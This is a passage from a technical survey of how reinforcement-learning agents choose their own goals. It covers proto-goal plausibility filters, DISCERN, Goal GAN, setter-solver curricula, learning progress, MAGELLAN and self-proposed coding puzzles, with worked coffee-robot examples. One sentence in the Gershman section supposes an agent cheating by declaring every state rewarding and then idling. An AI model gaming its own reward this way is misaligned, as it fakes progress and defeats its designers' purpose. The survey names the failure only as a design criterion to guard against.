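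Each observation comes with a row of bits, one per proto-goal, that records which proto-goals hold. The goal-conditioned policy takes its goals in the same format. In a goal, a single 1 specifies one feature, such as "cup in gripper", and two 1s specify two features that must hold at once.

### Three filters

To test a proto-goal g, the agent estimates two values, V_seek and V_avoid. The reward when g comes about is 1 for V_seek and −1 for V_avoid, and all other steps earn 0. V_seek(s, g) is therefore the discounted probability that an agent trying to achieve g from state s will succeed, and −V_avoid(s, g) is the discounted probability that g comes about even though the agent is trying to prevent it.

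A proto-goal has to pass three filters:

1. **Observed.** It has come about at least once in the agent's experience.
2. **Reachable.** The highest seek value over the sampled states is above a threshold: max V_seek(s, g) > τ₁.
3. **Controllable.** The average gap between seeking and avoiding is large enough: E[V_seek(s, g)] − E[−V_avoid(s, g)] ≥ τ₂.

In their larger experiments, Bagaria and Schaul set τ₁ to 0.5 and τ₂ to 0.1. The second filter is global, because a goal needs only one good starting state anywhere to pass it, whereas a learned initiation set records where a particular option works.

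The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the third inequality, which matters for anyone implementing the method. It defines a goal as uncontrollable if the gap is below τ₂, but then describes plausible goals as those that "satisfy" this condition, and the pseudocode in the appendix also keeps the goals with small gaps. Taken literally, the description and the pseudocode would both keep the skull and discard everything the agent can control.

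### A lamp, a key and two rooms

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the coffee robot is considering three proto-goals. The first is for a faulty lamp to be lit, which happens at random on half of all steps, whatever the robot does. The second is to reach a key three steps away. The third is to be in the kitchen and the study at once.

The lamp has a 50% chance of being lit on the next step. If it isn't lit, the robot faces the same situation one step later, so the seek value is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.91. Trying to keep the lamp off makes no difference, so the avoid value is also about 0.91. The robot can pick up the key on the third step, for a seek value of 0.9² = 0.81, or never pick it up, for an avoid value of 0.

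| Proto-goal | V_seek | −V_avoid | Gap | Times achieved | Novelty, 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is lit | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| The key is in the gripper | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 25 | 0.2 |
| The robot is in two rooms at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unlimited |

If these values are typical of the states the robot has visited, only the key passes all three filters. A test of reachability alone would keep the lamp because it has the highest seek value, and ranking by novelty alone would put the impossible goal first.

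The gap also measures control over timing. Suppose a robot's battery will run out on the third step if the robot races about and on the tenth if it stands still. The robot can't prevent this, but the values are 0.9² = 0.81 for racing about and 0.9⁹ = 0.39 for standing still, so the gap is 0.42 and "battery empty" counts as controllable. The useless dial on the kitchen wall also passes. The filters remove goals that the agent can't bring about, but they don't test whether the remaining goals are worth pursuing.

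### Estimating the values cheaply

With thousands of proto-goals, training a neural network to estimate both values for each would take far too much computation. Bagaria and Schaul use much rougher estimates. The agent:

- compresses each observation to 32 numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix;
- estimates each value as a weighted sum of these numbers;
- finds the weights with least-squares policy iteration, an older method that solves for them directly instead of making many small updates;
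- uses only 1,024 transitions from its memory at a time, and repeats the calculation about ten times a minute while the rest of the agent carries on learning.

Rough estimates are acceptable here because the agent uses them only to shorten the list. It chooses actions with a separate, much larger network.

If none of the 1,024 transitions achieves a proto-goal, the agent treats it as plausible by default. The paper does not discuss how this rule affects rare goals. If a proto-goal comes about once in 10,000 transitions, a random batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of missing it. The agent therefore usually treats the rarest goals, which also have the highest novelty, as plausible without testing whether it can reach or control them. It would never test an impossible goal, such as being in two rooms at once, so the first filter alone must exclude it.

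### Choosing among the remaining goals

The agent scores each plausible goal by

u(g) = R(g) + 1/√N(g),

where R(g) is the average task reward on the transitions that achieved g, and N(g) is the number of times the agent has achieved it. It then draws 100 goals with probabilities proportional to their scores. Suppose the coffee robot has picked up the key 25 times and opened the study door four times, both without reward, and has once put the cup on the desk for a reward of 1. The scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 2, so the probabilities are about 7%, 19% and 74%.

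To choose a goal, the agent sorts the goals into five groups by how long they usually take. It picks a group at random, draws five goals from that group in proportion to their novelty, and pursues the one it is most likely to achieve from where it is. Novelty and likelihood of success together serve as a proxy for learning progress, which is harder to measure. Bagaria and Schaul found that without the five groups, preferring the goal most likely to be achieved always hurt performance, probably because the agent kept choosing easy goals.

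In one attempt out of ten, the agent pursues the task's reward instead. After each attempt, it uses hindsight relabelling to learn about up to 15 of the goals it happened to achieve, favouring novel ones. This worked better than learning about all of them or choosing 15 at random.

### Combining mastered goals

The agent counts a goal as mastered once it has achieved it at least ten times overall and succeeded in more than 60% of its last ten attempts. It then joins pairs of mastered goals with a logical AND. For example, an agent that can pick up a key and reach a door gets a new proto-goal, reaching the door with the key. The designer therefore only needs to list the parts of useful goals.

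Many combinations of proto-goals are impossible. One of the test environments has 34 proto-goals, one for each of 25 taxi positions, five passenger positions and four destinations. They form 561 pairs, and 316 of these would put the taxi, the passenger or the destination in two places at once. All 316 would count as completely novel because they can never occur. Bagaria and Schaul report that without the plausibility filters, such combinations dominate the goal space and the agent makes no real progress.

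The paper's description implies that the first filter also applies to combinations. If so, the agent can pursue a pair of features only after both have held at the same time at least once by chance. Combining goals would then help the agent repeat a coincidence but not plan for something new. The coffee robot would have to wander into the study with the cup before it could practise taking it there.

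### A taxi, a river and a talking sheep

In SparseTaxi, a 5 × 5 grid, the agent has to pick up a passenger and drop them off at the right destination, and it is rewarded only for the drop-off. The plausible goals were at first positions of the taxi, and later included positions of the passenger. The four destination proto-goals never passed the plausibility test, because the destination stays fixed during an episode and the agent has no control over it. Over 20 runs, the agent learned the task quickly and reliably, and needed less experience than an ordinary learner that took 10% of its actions at random.

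Bagaria and Schaul also checked the controllability test on its own against known answers in three small worlds: the taxi grid with its fixed destination, a world with a timer that counted from 1 to 100, and one with pixels that lit up at random, as on a noisy television. The test correctly separated what the agent could control from what it could not, and became more accurate with more data.

The larger experiments compared R2D2 with and without proto-goals. In MiniHack, a set of puzzles based on the dungeon game *NetHack*, the agent had to push boulders into a river to make a bridge. Earlier novelty-seeking agents had solved only the easiest version. The proto-goals were the words in the game's messages, and the agent was not told which words mattered. "Water" became a goal because it appears when a boulder, or the player, falls in. Later, the combination of "boulder" and "water" became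 a goal, which the agent could achieve only by pushing a boulder into the river. The agent with proto-goals did better than R2D2 alone on every version of a narrow river, which varied in the number of monsters, and on a wide river with lava.

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the player changes the rules by pushing word blocks together to form sentences. Bagaria and Schaul designed a level in which the agent had to complete a sentence to create a way to win, and then touch the right object. The proto-goals recorded which of seven kinds of object stood on which square. R2D2 never earned a reward, even on smaller versions of the level, so they compared the agent with proto-goals to Agent57, which also seeks novelty. The agent with proto-goals solved the level within 200 million frames, while Agent57 made no progress in that time, even though they tried nine combinations of settings for it.

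With the best of those settings, Agent57 solved the level when it trained for up to a billion frames. Proto-goals therefore helped the agent learn faster, but novelty-seeking could also solve the level. Agent57 also was not given a list of meaningful features, and the researchers had built the level to require the kind of object-pushing that other agents neglected. The results for each large experiment come from only three runs.

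Removing parts of the agent showed which ones mattered on this level. If the agent never pursued the task's reward during training, it never solved the level when tested. It did best when it pursued that reward in ten per cent of attempts, and no other setting affected performance as much as this share. Choosing among the plausible goals by novelty and reward also helped, so filtering for plausibility was not enough by itself.

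### Where the filters go wrong

The number of possible proto-goals can be enormous, but each is still built from features that a designer chose to list. If the designer doesn't list the coffee's temperature, the robot can't make a goal of keeping the coffee hot. Bagaria and colleagues raise this objection in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, where the agent instead uses vision tools to pick out features from images.

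The first filter keeps the agent from aiming at anything it has never seen. The robot can't make delivering coffee a goal until it has delivered coffee once. In SparseTaxi this does little harm, because an agent pursuing one goal often reaches the next by accident. But an outcome that requires a long and precise series of steps may never happen that way.

Averaging over states can also reject a goal that the robot can control in only a few states. Suppose the robot can catch a falling cup only just after somebody knocks it off the table. If the gap is 0.8 in 1% of states and 0 in the rest, the average is 0.008, far below the threshold of 0.1. The cup would have to be falling in at least 12.5% of the sampled states for this goal to pass. Using the largest gap instead of the average would keep the goal, but the largest of a thousand rough estimates may exceed 0.1 by chance.

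The third filter can also reject a distant goal, even if the agent could achieve it every time. These estimates use a discount factor of 0.95, so if success takes 46 steps from a typical state, the seek value is 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 0.1, and the goal fails. It may pass later, once the agent has practised nearer goals and its memory contains more states from which it can reach the distant goal quickly.

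Recent work still uses discounted values. *Dream What I Can* (2026), from October, scores how reachable one state is from another by

R = E[γ^τ],

where τ is the number of steps before a robot first arrives, or infinity if it never does. The method learns this score from robot videos without recorded actions. It combines the score with an estimate of how useful each state is for the task, and uses the two to choose subgoals for training a visual planner.

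An agent can be more certain that a goal is reachable if it relies only on transitions it has actually made. *SUN* (2026) describes an agent that chooses the goals it is most uncertain about, but only if a chain of recorded transitions leads to them. In the version that counts transitions, the agent provably never selects an unreachable goal, however uncertain it is about it. It also never permanently rules out a goal once it has seen a path there. The guarantee does not cover whether the agent can control the outcome. The faulty lamp would pass, because the robot has often seen it go from dark to lit.

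### Telling control from coincidence

Estimates of control can be wrong when they are based on the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the coffee robot always drives to the kitchen at dusk, and the street lamps outside come on a moment later. If its observations don't include the time of day, it could wrongly infer from its records that driving to the kitchen switches on the street lamps.

*Discovering What You Can Control* (March 2026) uses experiments to find which variables an agent can control. The agent takes random actions, which can't depend on the time of day or anything else, and then runs a statistical test on each observed variable to see whether the actions changed it. A correction for the number of tests limits the share of false positives. In 12 continuous-control settings, the resulting list of controllable variables was nearly perfect. The list also improved later learning in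 cases where methods based on passive observation had mistaken coincidences for control.

Bagaria and Schaul's three checks happened to meet the same condition, because a random policy collected all the data. Their full agents learn from data they collect while pursuing goals, so the checks don't show how accurate the controllability test is in those agents. But random actions reveal control only over things they affect fairly often. A robot driving at random, for example, might never turn the handle of the study door.

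A feature that the agent can't control may still matter. The robot can't control which room the coffee order comes from, but it needs to know. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) points out that an agent loses such a feature if it keeps only what it can control, and also if it keeps only what it can predict and the feature is hard to predict. Only the reward distinguishes such a feature from irrelevant noise. Proto-goal filtering avoids this mistake because it removes the feature from the list of goals but leaves it in the observation. The taxi agent never tried to change the passenger's destination, but could still see it.

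### A reward that ignores what the agent can't control

Filtering works less well when each goal is a whole image. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, almost every screen contains fish that the player can't steer, so rejecting every image with an uncontrollable part would leave almost no goals. The agent can instead learn a reward that ignores the fish.

Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, introduced a method of this kind called DISCERN. Its objective is the mutual information between the goal image and the final image, so it resembles DIAYN with images in place of skill codes. Training repeats four steps:

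1. The agent draws a goal image from a store of its past observations.
2. It acts for a fixed number of steps, which was 50 in the Atari tests.
3. A network compares the final image with the true goal and with several decoys from the same store, and learns to pick out the true goal.
4. The agent's reward is the similarity between the final image and the goal in the features that this network has learned, from 0 to 1.

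The network cannot infer the agent's goal from the positions of the fish in the final image, so it learns to ignore them. Once the policy has learned to steer the submarine, the network can use the submarine's position to identify the goal. The policy and the network therefore improve together.

Warde-Farley and colleagues compared DISCERN with three other rewards, including one based on the distance between pixels. An attempt succeeded if the player's character finished within 10% of the playable area of its position in the goal image. DISCERN reached a large share of the goals in both *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and none of the other rewards led to reliable success in either game. On simulated control tasks seen through a camera, DISCERN did best on several but not all. No method succeeded at moving objects with a robot arm. In a three-dimensional maze, the agent learned to match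 the height of the horizon and the position of the wall in the goal image, but not to go to the right place.

On a task with a pole balanced on a moving cart, DISCERN learned to match the cart's position but ignored the pole's angle. Most of the angles in the goal images were unstable and therefore hard to hold. But a player can influence the pole, unlike the fish, so this result points to a weakness in the method. A feature that the policy has not yet learned to control carries no information about the goal, so the network may learn to ignore it, and the policy then gets no reward for learning to control it.

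Bagaria and colleagues note that DISCERN also keeps every feature the agent can control, whether or not it matters. For example, if the goal image shows a dial on the kitchen wall at seven, the robot has to set the dial to seven.

*CF-JEPA* (October 2026) moves the separation into the agent's model of the world. The model divides its summary of each image into a part that depends on the agent's actions and a part that changes on its own. Given a goal image, the agent plans with only the first part, so a moving background should not disturb it. This assumes that the two parts never affect each other, so a person who steps aside to let the robot through fits neither part.

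### Rejecting impossible targets during planning

Some agents plan with a generative network that proposes states to aim for, instead of choosing goals from a list or from memory. These networks sometimes propose states that can't occur. *FATE* (2026) defines the "feasibility gap" as the share of generated robot tasks that fall below a minimum feasibility score, and tries to repair those tasks rather than discard them.

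Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, train a separate network, the evaluator, to detect impossible targets. They distinguish two kinds of impossible target and illustrate them with a grid game in which the player has to avoid lava, find a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. The player can't drop either item after picking it up.

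| Target | In the game | For the coffee robot |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Standing next to the shield | Holding the cup |
| Permanently infeasible | A picture of the grid with no player in it | Being in two rooms at once |
| Infeasible from the current state | Having no sword, after picking it up | Holding the cup intact, after smashing it |

Proto-goal filters can miss goals that were once reachable but no longer are. If a robot has often held a cup, could do so from many states and had full control over it, the goal of holding the cup passes all three tests even after the cup has broken.

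Hindsight relabelling makes such mistakes more likely. It usually takes its targets from the same episode, so the agent sees few targets that it can't reach and may be far too optimistic about reaching them. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the evaluator on a mixture of targets. Half come from the same episode. A quarter come from other episodes in the same layout, where the player may have found the shield first instead of the sword. The last quarter are targets that the generator has just proposed, including impossible ones.

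The evaluator learns D(s, g), the number of steps the agent's policy needs to get from state s to target g. After each step from s to s′, it updates the estimate towards

1 + D(s′, g),

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target and infinite if the episode ends there without success. For an impossible target, every update adds a step and none ever brings the estimate back to zero, so it grows without limit. Nobody has to label the target as impossible.

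The network outputs a probability for each of 16 bins, which represent the number of steps needed to reach the target. Adding up the first few bins gives the chance of arriving within that many steps, so the same evaluator works for agents that plan one step ahead and agents that plan further. The last bin covers every longer time, including never, so the evaluator can't distinguish a target 20 steps away from an impossible one.

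Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to three existing agents without changing how those agents work:

- Skipper builds a small map of proposed targets and plans a route through it.
- LEAP plans a sequence of subgoals that leads to the final goal.
- Dyna imagines single steps and learns from them as if they had happened.

Skipper and LEAP trained on 50 layouts and then faced new ones with less or more lava. In the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the subgoals the generator proposed could never be reached, and another 5% could not be reached from the current state. A plan fails if any of its subgoals is impossible. With three subgoals drawn at random, the chance that at least one is impossible is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. The risk is higher in practice because a planner searches for short routes, and an impossible state can seem to offer a shortcut. LEAP failed so often on the 12 × 12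 version of the game that the researchers tested it on an 8 × 8 version.

Over 20 runs per experiment, the evaluator helped both agents choose fewer impossible targets and do better on new layouts. The best training mixture depended on the environment. Skipper benefited most from targets taken from other episodes in the sword-and-shield game, and from generated targets in a simpler game where nothing becomes impossible later. Dyna discarded an imagined step if the evaluator gave it less than a 5% chance of happening. Its value estimates became more accurate and its performance improved.

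The researchers ran all of these tests on small grids, where they could calculate the right answers. They also built a version for DreamerV2, which learns from images and simulates long sequences of steps, but they lacked the computing power to produce results. Like skill chains and the filters for proto-goals, the evaluator works only for goals that are either met or not met.

The evaluator's estimates also depend on the agent's current policy. If the robot can't yet open the study door, every target inside the study looks infeasible, although an hour of practice might change that. Rejecting those targets during planning avoids a bad plan, but an agent that used the same test to decide what to practise might never learn to open the door.

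## Choosing goals of the right difficulty

A goal can pass every plausibility test and still be a poor choice for the agent's next practice session. A goal passes Bagaria and Schaul's reachability test if the agent can reach it from just one starting state. If the coffee robot can open the study door when its gripper is already on the handle, that goal passes, even if the robot fails every time it starts from its charger. Driving to the kitchen also passes, although the robot already succeeds 19 times out of 20. An agent learns little from either kind of goal, because it gets almost no reward when it keeps failing and has little to improve when it keeps succeeding.

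The agent therefore needs a measure of difficulty that changes as it learns. The proto-goal agent used a rough substitute, picking the most achievable of a few novel goals. Other methods estimate the agent's success rate on each goal, or how fast that rate is changing.

### Goals between two bounds

*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines a goal of intermediate difficulty as one that the current policy achieves with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The lower bound excludes goals that the agent would rarely reach. Ten attempts have a 65% chance of including at least one success when the success rate is 0.1, but only a 1% chance when it is 0.001. The upper bound stops the agent from repeating goals it has mastered. Any lower bound under 0.25 and any upper bound over 0.75 gave much the same results.

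Their method, Goal GAN, generates such goals with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. It repeats three steps:

1. The generator proposes new goals. The agent practises on these and on a sample of earlier goals, which make up a third of the total and help it remember what it has learned.
2. The agent calculates its success rate on each goal and labels the goal as inside or outside the bounds.
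3. The discriminator learns to recognise goals inside the bounds, and the generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator accepts.

The first goals come from states that the untrained policy happens to visit, so the agent can achieve some of them from the start.

The main tests used a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach any requested position, either in an open square or in a U-shaped maze. Over ten runs, Goal GAN learned faster than an agent that chose goal positions at random and one trained by self-play, in which a second policy sets the goals. It also beat SAGG-RIAC, an older method that divides the space of goals into regions and chooses among them based on learning progress. In these tests, SAGG-RIAC kept returning to areas it had already divided finely, so it was slow to expand into new ones.

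Only about 20% of the goals in training fell inside the bounds, but the agent learned almost as fast as one that drew goals at random and discarded those outside the bounds. That procedure needs vastly more attempts. The agent learned more slowly when Florensa and colleagues trained the generator on every attempted goal, whatever its difficulty, so the labels help even though the generator's goals match them only loosely.

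These agents did not use hindsight relabelling, which would probably make goals below the lower bound less of a waste.

### Validity, feasibility and coverage

Goal GAN's discriminator has to learn both which goals are possible and which of those suit the agent now. *Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) separates the two. A goal is valid if some policy has a chance of achieving it. Its feasibility is the probability that the current agent will achieve it. Coverage is the variety of the proposed goals, measured by their entropy.

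Their system has three parts. The solver is the agent. The judge is a network that predicts the solver's chance of success on a goal. The setter is a network that receives a target feasibility f, drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and proposes a goal to match. The setter's training combines three objectives:

- For validity, it becomes more likely to propose goals that the solver has achieved, including by accident.
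- For feasibility, it reduces the squared difference between the judge's estimate and f, with both expressed as log-odds.
- For coverage, it increases the entropy of its proposals.

The setter therefore proposes goals at every level of difficulty, where Goal GAN aims for a single band. Racanière and colleagues removed the objectives in turn, with three runs for each version:

| Task | What the solver had to do | Effect of removing objectives |
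|---|---|---|
| Single colours | Find or create a requested colour in the centre of its view, in a three-dimensional room | Several subsets of the three objectives were enough |
| Colour pairs | Get two requested colours side by side | Removing any one made performance substantially worse |
| Alchemy | Combine objects on a grid to make a requested object | Validity and coverage were necessary; feasibility only made results more consistent |

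In the colour-pair task, few of the goals the setter could express were possible. A setter trained for coverage alone proposed a very wide range of goals, but most were impossible or far too hard. Without the coverage objective, the goals were less varied early in training and became even less varied later. The evidence for using all three objectives comes mainly from this task, and the alchemy result shows that matching difficulty is sometimes optional.

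The setter-solver method matched Goal GAN on a simple task of moving to a requested location and did better on both colour tasks, where Goal GAN tended to choose goals that were too easy. Racanière and colleagues suspect that Goal GAN's discriminator used most of its capacity to tell possible goals from impossible ones. They had rewritten Goal GAN to run alongside their own solver, so their changes may explain part of the difference.

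The judge can also learn from a single attempt per goal because it generalises from similar goals, whereas Goal GAN needs several attempts to estimate each success rate. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of Goal GAN that also uses a learned success predictor to label goals.

A goal of the right difficulty may still be useless. Racanière and colleagues give the example of training a self-driving car to do flips. When they knew which goals mattered, they added an objective that drew the setter's proposals towards those goals. In one test, the goals that mattered were pairs of 12 bright colours. Agents that practised only those pairs learned nothing, agents with the ordinary setter learned them eventually, and agents with the targeted setter learned them much sooner. *All Life is Problem Creation*, a NeurIPS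 paper, takes this further by rewarding an environment-generating network according to how much its environments improve the agent's performance on a target task.

### Following the change in success rate

Learning progress is the recent change in the agent's success rate on a goal. In Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, a simulated robot arm divides its goals into kinds, such as reaching, pushing and stacking, and measures progress on each kind. It spends a tenth of its episodes testing itself without exploratory actions. Its progress is its average result on the latest batch of tests minus its average on the batch before. The probability of choosing kind i is

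p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LPᵢ| / Σ |LPⱼ|,

where N is the number of kinds, LPᵢ is the progress on kind i, and ε is the share of choices made at random.

Suppose the coffee robot has three goals:

| Goal | Success rate before | Success rate now | Between 0.1 and 0.9? | When the setter proposes it | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the study door | 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes | For middling values of f | 0.20 |
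| Drive to the kitchen | 0.95 | 0.95 | No | For high values of f | 0 |
| Load the dishwasher | 0 | 0 | No | For values of f near 0, if at all | 0 |

Goal GAN's rule and learning progress both pick the door. The setter also picks the door for much of the range of f, but it still picks some easy goals and may try the dishwasher. With ε = 0.2, the formula gives the door a probability of about 87% and each of the other goals about 7%. The random choices are necessary because the robot makes no progress on either an impossible goal or one that is merely too hard for now. If it never tried the dishwasher again, it could not find out that learning to open doors had made loading the dishwasher easier.

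The two rules disagree when success depends on luck. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Minecraft. A player can collect jungle planks only after starting in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of games, even a perfect player has a success rate of 0.2 on this goal. Goal GAN's rule would keep choosing the goal forever, although learning progress on it falls to zero once the player has mastered it. Florensa and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that some policy can achieve every reachable goal reliably.

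### Why forgotten goals come back

When one network learns many goals, practising some can make it worse at others. Suppose the robot's success rate for driving to the kitchen falls from 0.95 to 0.75 while it practises opening the door. Its progress on the kitchen goal is −0.20, so a rule that counts only gains would ignore that goal. A rule that uses the absolute change gives it 0.20, the same as the door. With ε = 0.2, the robot now chooses each of these two goals with a probability of about 47%, so it returns to the kitchen before it has completely forgotten the way.

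Kanitscheider and colleagues compared the two versions on an agent that had to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request. When they chose goals only by gains, the agent repeatedly forgot and relearned how to obtain many items. Choosing by absolute change prevented this, and the agent learned to obtain 82 items at least 5% of the time, compared with 17 for an agent that practised items at random.

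Learning progress explains only part of that difference, because the better agent also received a bonus that the agent with 17 items did not. The bonus rewarded it for collecting any item it could not yet obtain reliably, even when it had been asked for a different one. Adding the bonus to random practice helped considerably, and the learning-progress curriculum raised the total further. Each result comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors.

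An agent meant to master many goals may also prioritize the ones it is still bad at. Colas and colleagues' survey of self-directed agents describes a score that multiplies absolute progress by one minus the success rate. The door scores 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 and the half-forgotten kitchen 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, so the robot gives the door priority but still returns to the kitchen.

### The cost of measuring progress

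An estimate of progress is the difference between two estimated success rates, each with its own error. If a goal's true success rate is p, an estimate from n attempts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true rate stays at 0.5, two estimates from 20 attempts each will typically differ by about 0.13 by chance, which is more than half of the door's real improvement of 0.20. With 200 attempts per estimate, the typical difference by chance is about 0.04.

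Taking the absolute value makes this worse, because errors in the estimated success rate count as progress in both directions. These errors are largest for goals that succeed half the time and zero for goals that always fail. With too little data, a learning-progress rule therefore tends to go back to choosing goals of intermediate difficulty, including those that depend on luck.

The agent also has to choose how far back to look when estimating its progress, because the change over a short period is mostly noise and an estimate over a long period misses recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues use two running averages. The first follows the latest results closely, the second follows the first with a delay, and the difference between them is the estimate of progress. This estimate uses all the past results but lags behind the agent's real progress.

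Measuring every goal separately becomes impractical when there are thousands. Twenty attempts at each of 25,000 goals make 500,000 attempts for a single round of estimates. Grouping goals, as CURIOUS does, reduces the number of attempts, but a designer has to define the groups. Grouping can also hide differences between goals in the same group, and it does not account for the possibility that practice in one group helps in another.

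### Predicting progress from the wording of a goal

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use a language model to share evidence between similar goals. If an agent has just learned to grow a tomato, it can probably grow a cucumber too, and a language model can learn this connection without anyone defining a group of plants. The method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the goal and a description of the scene, and a small network on top of it predicts the agent's probability of success.
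2. The predictor trains on the outcomes of the last 5,000 attempts, favouring recent ones.
3. The agent keeps old copies of the predictor. Its estimate of learning progress is the absolute difference between what the newest and oldest copies predict for the same goal.
4. It chooses goals in proportion to this difference, with a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20%.

A single success can therefore change the estimates for many goals, including goals the agent has never tried.

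The test environment, Little-Zoo, is a small world described entirely in text. The agent can pick up objects, water seeds to grow plants, feed plants to young herbivores, and feed grown herbivores to young carnivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, for example because the scene contained no water. Another 16% required only picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. An agent that chose goals at random would therefore try to grow a carnivore only about once in a thousand attempts. The agent was a 248-million-parameter version of the language model Flan-T5, trained for 500,000 episodes. Each method had eight runs.

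MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Random choice did not, nor did an agent that measured progress separately for each goal. With 500,000 episodes and 25,000 goals, that agent averaged only 20 attempts per goal. A method with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, but the experts had put all the impossible goals in their own group, so the agent did not have to work out for itself which goals were plausible.

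Gaven and colleagues also tested the predictions on goals that the agents had not seen in training. These are the average differences between predicted and actual success rates over the course of training:

| Goals | MAGELLAN | Progress measured per goal | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick something up | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
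| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The method that measures each goal separately predicts a success rate of 0 for any goal it has never tried. Its score on carnivores was perfect only because its agents never learned to grow them. The comparison with expert groups is more informative. MAGELLAN is nearly as accurate as the method that uses them, though both overestimated success on carnivores.

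The language model had to keep learning for this to work. When Gaven and colleagues kept its internal representation of goals fixed, the agent got no further than growing plants. Ordinary knowledge of language was therefore not enough, and the model had to reorganise goals by what the agent could do.

Finding the first signs of progress remained a weakness. In the full set of about 20 million goals, 92% were impossible and nearly all the rest involved only picking things up. Choosing goals at random took too long to find anything else worth practising, so the researchers used a smaller set with a more favourable mixture. They also caution that their results, which come from a small model in a controlled text world, may not extend to real settings.

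### What a rule for choosing goals should do

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks what would make a good rule for an agent that chooses its own goals. The rule should lead the agent to pursue a broad range of goals instead of cycling among a few. It should favour goals the agent can achieve now, and let the agent move on once it has achieved them. It should reuse calculations the agent already makes, and should not depend heavily on how a designer describes the state. It should also be hard to cheat, because an agent that can choose its own rewards might otherwise declare every state rewarding and then do nothing.

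Choosing the goal with the highest value fails the first of these criteria, because the coffee robot would drive to the kitchen forever. Gershman proposes expected prediction error instead. When an agent pursues a goal, its prediction error at each step is

δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ),

where V̂ is its current estimate of the goal's value. Many agents already calculate this number to update their estimates. In the discounted sum δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …, each estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If V̂ stays fixed during the attempt, the expected total is

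U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s),

the goal's true value minus the agent's estimate. The agent should choose goals that will turn out better than it expects.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the robot's estimate for the door lags behind its ability. The true value is 0.50 and the estimate is 0.30, so U = 0.20. The estimates for the kitchen and the dishwasher are correct, so U = 0 for both. The rule picks the door until the estimate catches up. If the robot declared every state rewarding, U would be large at first and return to 0 only once the estimate rose to match, so the protection works only in the long run. Gershman also proposes a weighted average of U and V, which keeps some preference for valuable goals after learning is complete.

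The rule differs from absolute learning progress when performance drops. If the kitchen's true value has fallen to 0.75 and the estimate is still 0.95, U is −0.20 and the robot avoids the kitchen. Gershman regards this as an advantage, because an agent attracted to both positive and negative errors may spend a long time in bad states. In the Minecraft experiments, however, choosing goals only by gains led to repeated forgetting.

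The evidence for the proposal is mathematical argument and findings from psychology and neuroscience. In one experiment, four- and five-year-olds who were asked to fetch a pencil mostly took one within easy reach. When asked to make a game of it, they tended to choose a pencil they had to jump for. In a gambling study, people's reports of their moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on whether recent outcomes had been better or worse than expected. Both findings fit the theory, but the children's choices would also fit a preference for learning progress.

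Gershman reports no experiments with artificial agents and describes the framework as "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". One obstacle is that V̂ is already the agent's best estimate of V. To choose a goal by the difference between V and V̂, the agent has to predict where its estimates are too low, and if it could do that reliably, it could correct them.

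## Language-model agents that write their own tasks

MAGELLAN uses a language model to predict which goals from a fixed set are worth practising. A language model can also write the goals. If asked what the coffee robot could practise, it is more likely to suggest fetching milk or clearing the desk than holding the gripper 31 millimetres above the floor, because it has learned from human writing which outcomes people care about. Earlier methods needed a designer to supply that knowledge. But the model may also suggest goals that are impossible in the robot's surroundings, such as carrying the cup upstairs in a flat that has no stairs.

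In most recent systems, the agent is a language model that writes problems as the proposer and practises on them as the solver. Each problem needs a question that has an answer and a way to mark that answer, and the proposer can get either wrong.

### Puzzles that Python can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to write small Python puzzles and to solve them. Each puzzle is built from a program, an input and an output. If the program returns n² + 1, for example, the input 4 gives the output 17. There are three kinds of puzzle:

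- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input 4, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output 17, and finds an input that produces it. Python marks the answer by running the program, so −4 is also correct.
- **Induction.** The solver sees half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a short message about the program. It writes a program that must also get the other half right.

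The proposer writes the programs, inputs and messages, and Python computes the outputs, so the proposer never has to supply an answer key. Training began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. For deduction and abduction puzzles, the proposer's prompt contains six earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different.

A proposed program has to pass three checks. It must run without an error and return something. It must not use certain modules, such as those for random numbers, the clock or starting other programs. And it must return the same output when run twice.

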